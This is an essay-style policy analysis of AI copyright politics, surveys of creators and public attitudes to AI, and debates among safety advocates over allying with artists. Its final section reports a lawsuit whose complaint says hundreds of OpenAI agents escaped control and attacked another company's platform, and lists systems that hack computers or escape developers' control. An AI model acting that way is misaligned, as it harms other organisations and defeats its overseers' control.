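On 30 September 2026 Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz, who had supported the bill in committee, objected, saying it was not ready. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he worried the bill might apply to satire from sites such as The Onion or to the AI-generated videos that Trump shares. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who sponsored the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

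The free-speech problem was real, though Cruz also had reasons to resist Blackburn after she abandoned their deal. The day before, he had used the same method to block a separate AI safety bill. He had now blocked federal bills sought by artists and safety advocates on consecutive days, even though neither bill would have passed as part of a trade for state laws.

By early December Congress had not replaced the states' AI laws with a national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reported that Democrats would control both chambers from January and that a federal standard might follow. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act may have to introduce it a fifth time. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, but like any senator he will still be able to object to unanimous consent.

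## What surveys show about who objects to AI and why

Musicians, parents and AI safety advocates all opposed the freeze on state AI laws, but they may have had different complaints. In recent surveys, most creators object less to AI itself than to companies that use their work without asking or paying. Much of the public agrees with them when asked, but worries more about jobs, privacy and misinformation. People often rank losing control of AI near the bottom of a list of concerns, yet most Republicans and most Democrats think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

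### What creators want

By far the largest survey of creators covered 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 per cent did not know whether an AI company had trained on their work. Among those who knew their work had been used, only 7 per cent had given permission. Many writers would accept training on certain terms: 91 per cent wanted the developer to ask first, 96 per cent wanted fair payment and 87 per cent wanted credit.

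Those percentages do not show how many writers would sell a licence. A novelist who would refuse every offer could still say that permission matters. About 81 per cent welcomed the idea of a collective licence, but the society earns its income from collecting such fees, so it had a financial interest in asking.

Novelists are gloomier about AI than that survey might suggest, although many use it. In 2025 Clementine Collett of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 publishers, agents and other insiders. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59 per cent of the novelists knew that developers had trained on their books without permission. Thirty-nine per cent said AI had already reduced their income, often because they had lost the other work that supported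 their novels, and 85 per cent expected to earn less in future. Yet a third used AI, mostly to look things up, and 80 per cent agreed that it benefited parts of society.

Two-thirds of Collett's respondents thought romance writers were extremely exposed to competition from AI, which is an opinion about market dilution rather than evidence of lost sales.

Translators and illustrators had reported losing work more than a year earlier. Theatrefullstop's *A third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI* describes a survey by the Society of Authors in January 2024. The society has 12,500 members and received nearly 800 responses, including some from non-members. Because so few replied, people who had lost work may be overrepresented. The translators' and illustrators' complaint also differs from the novelists'. A licence fee for old translations would not replace the commissions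 a translator used to get from publishers.

More than 850 scholarly book authors answered open-ended questions in a survey. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that most did not oppose generative AI but strongly favoured consent, credit and payment. Credit may matter most to these academics, as it does with their journal articles.

Musicians and video makers disagree mainly about how much AI use is acceptable. Uppbeat, a company that supplies music and other material to creators, surveyed 1,792 of them in February and March 2026. Only 6.7 per cent considered fully AI-generated content acceptable, but nearly 60 per cent were willing to use AI tools in their own work, according to Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026*. Creators aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools. The first figure is probably so low because "fully" excluded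 work such as a song that a person wrote and an AI system helped to mix. *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) presented the survey as evidence that human artists are "winning the culture war", although Uppbeat did not survey their audiences.

None of these surveys concentrated on actors or session musicians, so union demands are still the best evidence of what performers want. Union leaders may hold stronger views than their members. The surveys of writers share a weakness with the British government's consultation, because people chose whether to reply. Even so, creators in very different occupations gave similar answers about consent and payment, but differed widely about using AI themselves.

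### What the public thinks about training on copyrighted work

On 3 May 2024 the polling company YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Forty-four per cent said no, 20 per cent said yes and 36 per cent were unsure. When YouGov asked a separate question that year, 28 per cent thought AI companies rarely or never ask permission to use someone's material, and 22 per cent thought they usually or always do. Many people evidently did not know how developers get their data.

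Newer polls show much larger majorities, but most of them come from organisations campaigning on the issue. In October 2026 the Australian record labels' trade body, ARIA, published a poll of 1,524 adults by RedBridge Group. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 78 per cent wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission, and 9 per cent wanted to remove it. Support for keeping it was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, income and education group.

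Australians may feel more strongly than Americans did two years earlier, but the question's wording probably contributed to the result too. RedBridge asked people whether to keep an existing protection or remove it for AI companies, and someone with no settled opinion might prefer to leave the law alone. ARIA's headline, *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*, used the phrase "big tech", which the public may like even less than "AI companies".

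In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group that supports OpenAI in the New York case, published a British poll by Freshwater Strategy that produced the opposite headline. Advanced Television's *British voters back AI-friendly copyright reform* (2026) reports that voters supported rules that would "enable" AI research and training in Britain. The poll also found that 68 per cent of voters used AI assistants and that 72 per cent of those users had benefited. Voters who have just thought about the time AI saves may be more generous to developers. A person could also favour AI training in Britain and still want developers to pay for the books they use.

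The Human Artistry Campaign has polled Americans at least twice. Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025) reports that 87 per cent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters agreed that developers should get permission from writers and artists, and that people need "effective guardrails" against exploitation. The campaign released the survey, conducted by two polling firms, in July 2025, a week after the Senate rejected the freeze on state laws. As Hot Air reported it, the figure combines two separate ideas, so a Trump voter who fears deepfakes of children but has never thought about training data could easily agree with the whole statement.

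These polls support the claim that unlicensed training is unpopular, but they are much weaker evidence that eight in ten people have a firm view about it, since more than a third of YouGov's respondents had no answer.

### Jobs, control and regulation

Americans are more certain about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 5 per cent expected more jobs.

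Jobs also came first in a much larger survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned from YouGov. In November and December 2025, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over chose the harms that concerned them personally from a list of twenty and rated how worried they were. Sixty-four per cent worried about job losses, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reported that AI "going rogue" came last, at 27 per cent. Anthropic builds AI and has a commercial interest in the results, but it also warns publicly about losing control of AI, so it is hard to guess which way the wording might be biased.

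Other pollsters have found much more fear of powerful AI by asking differently. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans thought AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while only 17 per cent thought it would be mostly beneficial. Blue Rose asked people to assume such an AI exists, whereas Anthropic asked what worried them now. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be disastrous but is unlikely could answer "harmful" to Blue Rose and not select rogue AI as a worry in Anthropic's survey.

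Blue Rose, which also tests political messages for Democrats, got very different answers to two of its questions about AI. Asked about AI's "long-term impact" on society, 18 per cent of respondents were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic. Optimism rose to 44 per cent, with 41 per cent pessimistic, when the question was about the "future development" of AI. Blue Rose also found that AI ranked 29th of 39 political issues in importance, but had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

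Fear of losing control was more prominent in a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First in countries including the United States, India, Nigeria and Japan. It was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). The Americans in Anthropic's survey chose from a list that included nineteen other harms, many of them closer to daily life.

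Safety campaigners have noticed that ordinary harms move people more than the threat of extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, argued that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, and supported this with tests of different messages. They say concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

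The results of polls on slowing AI depend heavily on the options offered. In early 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found that 56 per cent of voters wanted AI progress stopped or significantly slowed, while 27 per cent disagreed. When Anthropic let people choose three measures from a list, 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety and 47 per cent chose making AI companies legally liable for harm. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules at all. Respondents often choose the moderate option when the alternatives are extreme, though the institute also tested other wordings.

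#### Differences between the parties

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides the best independent comparison. The centre surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, mostly the same people. It used a probability-based panel, which should represent the public better than a panel of volunteers. Respondents said whether they expected AI to have a positive effect, a negative effect or an equal mix of both on various parts of life over the next ten years.

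| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 69% | 74% | 65% |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| AI will be bad for the creative arts (spring survey) | 43% | 49% | 40% |

Democrats were more pessimistic throughout, but the parties differed less about the arts than about jobs or regulation. Adults under 30 were especially worried about the arts (53 per cent, against 32 per cent of people aged 65 and over). But a negative answer doesn't necessarily mean support for copyright, since someone might expect AI to fill streaming services with bad songs and have no opinion about who should license the training data.

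Republicans sometimes support specific safety rules at least as much as Democrats do. A University of Maryland survey that repeated questions from 2024 found that 82 per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats would let the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Annenberg found a wider gap between the parties, which may be because it asked whether government has done "too little", and people may answer that by judging government in general.

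### Do the same people hold both worries?

Most of these polls cannot show whether people who want developers to ask permission also fear losing control of AI. In its early 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about slowing AI and about the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. They supported the lawsuit, but only after hearing what the newspaper alleged. The institute did not report how many voters both wanted to slow AI and supported the lawsuit.

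The University of Maryland asked the same people about both safety audits and training data, and 74 per cent wanted companies to give the government information about training. That disclosure was meant to help auditors, whereas California's AB 412 was meant to help copyright owners.

The Human Artistry Campaign's second poll, in March 2026, covered both guardrails and copyright. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that both had strong support across the parties. When two views are that popular, many people must hold both, even if the views are unrelated. If 75 per cent of respondents support each, for example, at least half must support both. It would be more useful to know whether people who feel strongly about one also tend to feel strongly about the other.

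The website Clearer Thinking came closer to answering this in October 2025. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports how 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rated sixteen concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by jobs. AI plagiarism came ninth and superintelligence thirteenth. Plagiarism averaged less than half a point higher than superintelligence, according to figures a commenter listed on the LessWrong version, *What concerns people about AI*.

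People who worried more about one of the sixteen concerns generally worried more about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Being conservative or progressive did not predict concern about either plagiarism or superintelligence. This suggests that overlapping groups, rather than rival ones, hold the two worries.

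But some people may give high ratings to everything, which would produce the same pattern. Clearer Thinking described plagiarism as AI that replicates works without permission or credit, so someone who objected only to training might have given plagiarism a low score. The survey introduced superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario", which may have made it seem less urgent. The study measured worry, and a person can be extremely worried without joining a campaign or changing their vote.

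### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics of AI safety advocates argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Through Prolific, a paid survey website, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and they balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

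The experiment had four groups of participants. The first read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short opening text. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits. In the final experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The second experiment added the last two ratings because the researchers realised that the original question, which asked what AI "will cause or be capable of causing", might mix likelihood with seriousness.

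The warnings did increase fear of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. But every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms was more mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they made immediate harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual standard for a statistically reliable result,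 which is a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no drop.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In their results section, Hoes and Gilardi themselves claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. That result is still useful because they repeated the test on large samples and published their hypotheses beforehand. Clearer Thinking's correlations also fit the idea that worrying about one AI risk does not make people worry less about another.

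However, reading five headlines in an online survey is a poor substitute for months of news coverage. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, so their findings may not apply to artists' complaints about training. The article also gives no estimate of whether stories about present harms make people less worried about catastrophe. This reverse effect would matter more to safety advocates considering an alliance with artists.

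The experiments also didn't measure what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift even if individuals stay worried about both kinds of harm. For example, a legislative committee with one day for hearings on AI may have to choose between deepfakes and extinction.

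## Whether safety advocates should ally with copyright campaigners

AI safety advocates were arguing about an alliance with artists before the illustrators sued. In December 2022, many artists protested against AI pictures on the portfolio website ArtStation, and some planned to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. On LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, some people wanted to support the artists because stricter copyright might slow AI down.

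### Barnett's case against an alliance

Matthew Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) warned safety advocates against such an alliance. By "neo-luddites" he meant people who oppose AI mainly to protect their livelihoods. He objected to safety advocates campaigning for the policies artists wanted on the theory that any delay was better than nothing, but he didn't mind them saying that they also wanted delay, for a different reason.

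Barnett reasoned that AI progress depends on data, computing power and better algorithms, so a rule that restricts only data leaves developers free to advance through the other two. His main objection was that safety advocates should want rules that hold back dangerous systems more than they hold back alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and that copyright rules would do this only by coincidence.

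He also worried that a delay could end in a sudden jump. Suppose courts stopped developers from training on books until 2029, while chips and algorithms kept improving. If the Supreme Court then allowed the training, developers could add all the books to much larger models at once. Safety researchers would have missed the chance to study the models in between, which might have shown milder versions of the larger models' problems.

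Barnett also argued that a badly designed law would be hard to replace and could make alignment more difficult. He suggested that if developers could train only on public domain works, talking to a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. One reader added that models learn human values partly by imitating what people write, so a narrower range of authors could give them a poorer sense of those values.

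Barnett wrote that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping vaguely friendly groups pass poor regulations would be "desperate, but sensible". Otherwise he preferred to wait for laws aimed directly at the danger, because "human extinction is actually quite a natural thing to care about". Four of those five years have now passed, so advocates who expect such AI soon can use his exception to argue against waiting. But he was right that opportunities for more direct regulation would come, including SB 53 in California.

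### What his critics answered

Several readers thought Barnett had exaggerated what artists wanted. Most artists were asking developers to get permission or pay, and had not proposed training models only on century-old books. Others doubted that copyright would deprive alignment researchers of much. The most useful data might be people's ratings of a model's answers, which a company collects from its own users and testers.

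One critic argued that a law that makes alignment research harder could still be worthwhile if it hinders dangerous research more. Stricter copyright could reduce the income of companies building risky systems and set legal precedents that governments could apply to other kinds of AI. The critic also said Barnett had not explained why alignment researchers would suffer more than everyone else.

Another reader tried to work out when limiting data or computing power would help. This reader argued that developers using today's methods would need enormous resources to build an extremely powerful AI, because they would be finding the missing ingredients by brute force, and that the result would probably be unsafe. Someone who understood all the key algorithms but ignored safety would need far less, and building a safe system with the same knowledge would probably take an amount in between.

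The ideal limit would therefore rule out brute force but leave enough resources for the safe design. A stricter limit would allow more time, but if governments relaxed it gradually, someone could build the careless version before anyone had enough resources for the safe one. The reader was unsure of the overall answer. Copyright is also a poor tool for setting such a limit, because it restricts whose work a developer may use, not how much. A company that can buy or license enough text can train as large a model as it likes.

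The most practical reply was that safety advocates were too few to choose the regulations by themselves, so they would have to compromise with people who had other concerns. An artist who has lost work to AI might also be more willing than most people to believe that it threatens everyone. Barnett accepted some of the criticism. He said he was asking people to be careful, not to refuse all cooperation, but he would not endorse funding the artists' lobbyist.

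### The argument for a shared fight, and for lawsuits

In 2023 some safety advocates argued that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms were fighting the same companies. They said a few developers were making decisions that affected everyone, with little outside control. They thought the remedy was to limit the companies' power, whether their products turned out to be biased and unreliable or superhumanly capable. Supporters pointed out that even small coalitions had held back research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

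That comparison makes the task look easier than it is, since few businesses were earning money from geoengineering. The argument also applies poorly to some of the artists' allies. It was mainly about cooperation with researchers who study harms such as bias, who usually have nothing to sell to AI companies. Record labels and newspapers do, and many have become the companies' business partners.

Other advocates proposed paying for artists' lawsuits. They argued that new laws might take years and that lobbyists would weaken any law based on estimates of risk, whereas copyright law already existed and a company could only defend itself in court. They compared safety advocates to environmentalists who help villagers block a coal plant. If the villagers win, the plant may never open, even if they care only about the view.

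The prediction about lobbying was largely right, since California dropped audits and liability for disasters before Newsom signed SB 53. But AI companies had more options in court than the advocates expected. Anthropic settled with the authors, and Suno and Udio bought licences from record labels that had sued them. A disputed book is also easier to replace than a site for a power station, because under Judge Alsup's ruling a company could buy a second-hand copy and scan it.

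Critics of the plan warned that a lost case could set a precedent that helped the companies. This has since happened with the ruling against the GitHub Copilot plaintiffs, which Anthropic is using in its own defence. A safety organisation that pays for a weak copyright case could therefore leave AI companies in a stronger position.

### What copyright has cost Anthropic

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is the best available test of whether copyright can slow a leading developer by making AI more expensive. The company disclosed its revenue and spending commitments in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, which Fortune described that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

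| Compared with | Amount | The settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 107% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About 9% |
| Future spending commitments | $895 billion | About 0.2% |

At the 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days. That sum still matters to a company that had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Any single payment also looks small beside the commitments because they cover many years. But the commitments are mostly for the computing and infrastructure Anthropic needs to train and run more powerful models, and the settlement evidently did not prevent Anthropic from making them.

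The $1.5 billion settlement was a much heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in 2025, because it exceeded the company's quarterly revenue. That revenue then grew twelvefold in a year. It might have grown even faster without the settlement, but an advocate who hoped the settlement would hold the company back would have been disappointed.

#### How a larger award could change the result

A trial could have been far more damaging. The maximum statutory damages for the books on the settlement list were about $72 billion, nearly thirteen years of revenue at Anthropic's 2025 rate and more than a year's even at its 2026 rate. Anthropic might not have survived such a verdict in 2025, which helps explain why it settled.

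Other developers face similar threats. Blake Reid, who opened the Colorado conference in November 2025, counted more than 50 American copyright suits over generative AI and put the potential statutory damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Silicon Flatirons. Awards on that scale could make investors reluctant to pay for new data centres. But they would fall on whichever companies had copied carelessly or lost in court, however dangerous their models were. If damages bankrupted one developer, a richer competitor could hire its researchers and rent its computers.

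An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could have a greater effect than damages. If a judge decided that a model itself was an unlawful copy, as the illustrators argue about Stability's model, the judge might forbid the developer to distribute it. The developer would then have to train a replacement without the disputed works, which could be expensive and take months.

But the copyright owners would control that injunction, and most of them want to be paid. If a safety advocate helped artists win one, the artists could soon give it up and let the company keep its model in exchange for royalties or licence fees. EFF predicted that the copyright suits would prove to be "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". EFF opposes the suits, so it has a reason to criticise them, but settlements by authors and record labels have since supported its prediction.

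A lasting injunction could instead cause political trouble. One person who replied to Barnett compared AI with climate policy, where voters accept bans on toxins they never wanted but resent paying more for petrol. Many people would be angry if a court switched off a chatbot they used every day. They might blame safety advocates who had supported the case, and hold it against them when they made later proposals unrelated to copyright.

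### Whom stricter copyright would slow

A general duty to license training data would hurt small developers most, for the reasons EFF gives. This could help safety, because governments can inspect five companies more easily than fifty, and SB 53's strictest rules already apply only to the richest developers. But those developers also build the most capable models, and a licence fee that would bankrupt a start-up would hardly delay them. Safety advocates who fear concentrated power would have another reason to dislike the result.

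The effect on foreign competitors is harder to judge. One of Barnett's readers feared that copyright would slow responsible Western projects while less responsible ones continued elsewhere. Large developers did tell the British government that they trained their main models abroad, and the operators of Anna's Archive said that most of the AI companies using their pirated books were Chinese. But foreign developers need more than access to books, and AI companies use the same argument against almost any regulation, including safety rules.

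The likelihood of a sudden jump depends on how much copyright slows developers. The restrictions could end abruptly, since an appeals court can reverse a ruling or a large copyright owner can sign a licence. But if developers can keep training on books they have bought and text they have licensed, they won't have much to catch up on when the restrictions end. Both the jump Barnett worries about and the useful delay his opponents hope for would therefore require stricter copyright than American courts have so far imposed.

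One reader of Barnett's post thought enforcing copyright might speed up AI development. Few companies tried to sell carefully selected training data in 2022, because developers could copy what they needed and sellers could not easily protect their collections. If developers had to pay, more companies would have a reason to assemble better data. Those companies would profit when developers trained more models, so they would be poor allies for anyone who wanted less training.

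#### What disclosure would reveal

Safety researchers and artists both have reasons to want developers to disclose their training data. A researcher might want to know whether a model learned from papers on making viruses more infectious, or from documents describing the tests that evaluators plan to use. But the rules artists have asked for, such as California's AB 412, would let copyright owners ask only about their own works.

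Lawsuits can force companies to reveal more than they would publish voluntarily. Because three authors sued Anthropic, the public knows which pirate collections its co-founder downloaded. But lawyers in a copyright case can demand only records that are relevant to copyright, and judges may keep the most sensitive ones secret. Lawyers in a case about a cyberattack, by contrast, can ask how the developer monitored its models.

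Safety advocates could join artists in seeking a broader disclosure law that would let independent researchers examine training data for dangerous material. AI companies would probably resist it even more than AB 412, since it would open all their training data to outsiders. Some copyright owners might also dislike it if the researchers received copies of their books.

### The price of unreliable allies

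The artists' political support has been worth having. Actors campaigned for SB 1047 without asking for anything in return, and musicians were part of the coalition behind the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against freezing state AI laws. Safety groups didn't have to take a position on whether AI training infringes copyright in either case.

A campaign for licences would be riskier, because AI companies can give copyright owners what they want and keep building more powerful models. In 2023, one safety advocate made this objection to funding artists' lawsuits, arguing that royalties, or a public income for people who lose their jobs, might satisfy most of the artists but would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The record labels' behaviour since then has been consistent with this objection. A label that receives a share of an AI company's sales may also want that company to grow.

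Safety advocates can make such side payments less harmful by choosing allies who want something AI companies cannot easily give them. The actors' union, for example, represents people whose work a capable enough AI could replace even if every film studio had licensed its films. The union could still settle for higher pay and job guarantees, but it would have more reason than a record label to keep caring about what the next models can do.

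Safety advocates who join such an alliance could also lose the trust of people inside AI companies. Critics of the plan to fund lawsuits warned that sympathetic employees would see copyright suits as harassment. Losing that trust would matter, because more than a hundred current and former AI company employees signed a letter supporting SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while authors were suing it. Defenders of the plan replied that years of friendly relations had not persuaded the companies to stop building more powerful models. They thought safety advocates should learn from animal welfare groups, which criticise companies publicly and press them for binding promises.

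Barnett raised a related problem when he called the alliance possibly "mildly dishonest". If a group campaigns for royalties when its main fear is extinction, opponents can reasonably ask whether it means what it says about artists. ARI, the safety group that fought the freeze on state laws, avoided this problem when it told senators that Cruz's compromise might not protect the ELVIS Act. The point about performers' rights was accurate, and ARI could make it without pretending that voice cloning was its main concern.

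### Where researchers and copyright owners disagree

Safety researchers who train their own models have a direct conflict with copyright campaigners. Suppose a university group wants to test whether removing biology papers from the training data makes a model less able to help with weapons. It has to train one model with the papers and one without. Publishers own many of those papers, so if the law required a licence for every work, the group might be unable to afford the experiment, while a large AI company could still pay.

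An exemption for research would reduce this conflict. Britain's existing exception and the final version of AB 412 both allowed for noncommercial research. But much safety research takes place inside AI companies or with their money and computers, so a noncommercial exemption might not cover it. Publishers would resist a wider exemption, fearing that companies would label ordinary product development as safety research.

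Outsiders who test finished models need a different kind of access. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks so they could study bias and other flaws in generative AI. The Office declined to recommend one in 2024 because it thought the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' terms of service and power to close accounts. A guaranteed right to test models would therefore help them more than any change to copyright, and a licensing rule would not provide that right.

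### Artists against superintelligence

Some artists have joined safety campaigns that make no demands about copyright. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities had signed it.

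TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* names Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Kate Bush, Grimes and the director Daniel Kwan among the entertainers who signed an open letter calling for a halt to superintelligence development. Bush had also taken part in the silent album protesting Britain's proposed copyright exception. Kwan and Gordon-Levitt helped found the Creators Coalition on AI two months after the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

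They did not all have the same fears. Fry warned that superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), which is close to what safety researchers say. Gordon-Levitt objected that companies wanted to build products that imitate people, seduce children and "turn us all into slop junkies", because such products would make the most money. Most of his complaints would also apply to chatbots that are nowhere near superintelligent.

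The two conditions in the letter let people with different fears support the same demand. Someone worried about extinction can insist on scientific consensus, and someone who dislikes what AI is doing to culture can withhold public support. AI companies would also find it harder to divide the signatories with money, because no licence would meet either condition. But signing a letter is easy for a celebrity, and no government has to act on it. A year later, Britain's government refused to support a bill banning superintelligence.

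#### A declaration without a copyright clause

A longer joint programme, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, followed in March 2026. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it has 34 principles and that its supporters include Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and religious groups. Its supporters want a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and publicly supported, a way to shut down powerful systems, and independent oversight of systems that people might be unable to control.

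The declaration also covers children's safety, monopolies and companies' liability for harm, but it does not mention copyright. The principle closest to copyright would let people delete their personal data from training sets. That would cover a novelist's private messages but generally not her published novels.

This silence probably broadened the coalition. The endorsers listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Ed Newton-Rex, who organised the musicians' protests against unlicensed training, and Lawrence Lessig of the free-culture movement. The actors' union also endorsed it, as did ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The RIAA, the Authors Guild and EFF are not among the organisations listed. They disagree about AI training, and none works mainly on the risks that safety advocates fear most.

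At a meeting hosted by the Vatican in July 2026, Nobel laureates and others signed another declaration, on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the meeting as an outgrowth of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. The meeting brought religious leaders and opponents of nuclear weapons closer to the AI safety cause, again without any agreement about copyright.

### The suit to freeze new models

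On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety; Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. ABC News described them as a coalition of online safety and consumer advocacy groups in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

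No artists' organisation or copyright owner is a plaintiff. Three of the four groups suing had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, and so had Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supplied one of their lawyers. Part of the coalition behind the declaration is therefore now in court, but the artists in it have not joined the lawsuit.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by describing how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped that July and attacked another company's platform. It then covers incidents involving an Australian health database, the Philadelphia police and vote counts in Georgia. It also quotes the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent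 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups challenge five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or surpasses people in general
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
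- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that they want the court to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

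Hacking is the easiest of these practices to challenge, because other laws already forbid it. No law clearly forbids companies from developing AI that is as intelligent as people, so the groups need to persuade a judge that doing so is unfair or a nuisance. Even if they prove that the companies allowed illegal hacking, the judge might order stricter containment and monitoring instead of a freeze. The companies could also argue that legislators, rather than a judge, should make such a large decision.

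The groups must also show that the companies harmed them, because a private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. An author can point to a pirated book, but a danger to the public isn't a loss of anyone's property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. If the court rejects that argument, it may never consider whether the models are dangerous.

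Unlike the writers who sued Anthropic, these plaintiffs want a court order rather than damages. The companies cannot end the case by buying a licence, though they could offer safety measures in a settlement. A victory would also give safety advocates what they want, whereas a copyright victory would help them only if it happened to slow development. But copyright owners have a long-established right to sue over copying, so they are much more likely to get past the early stages of a case.

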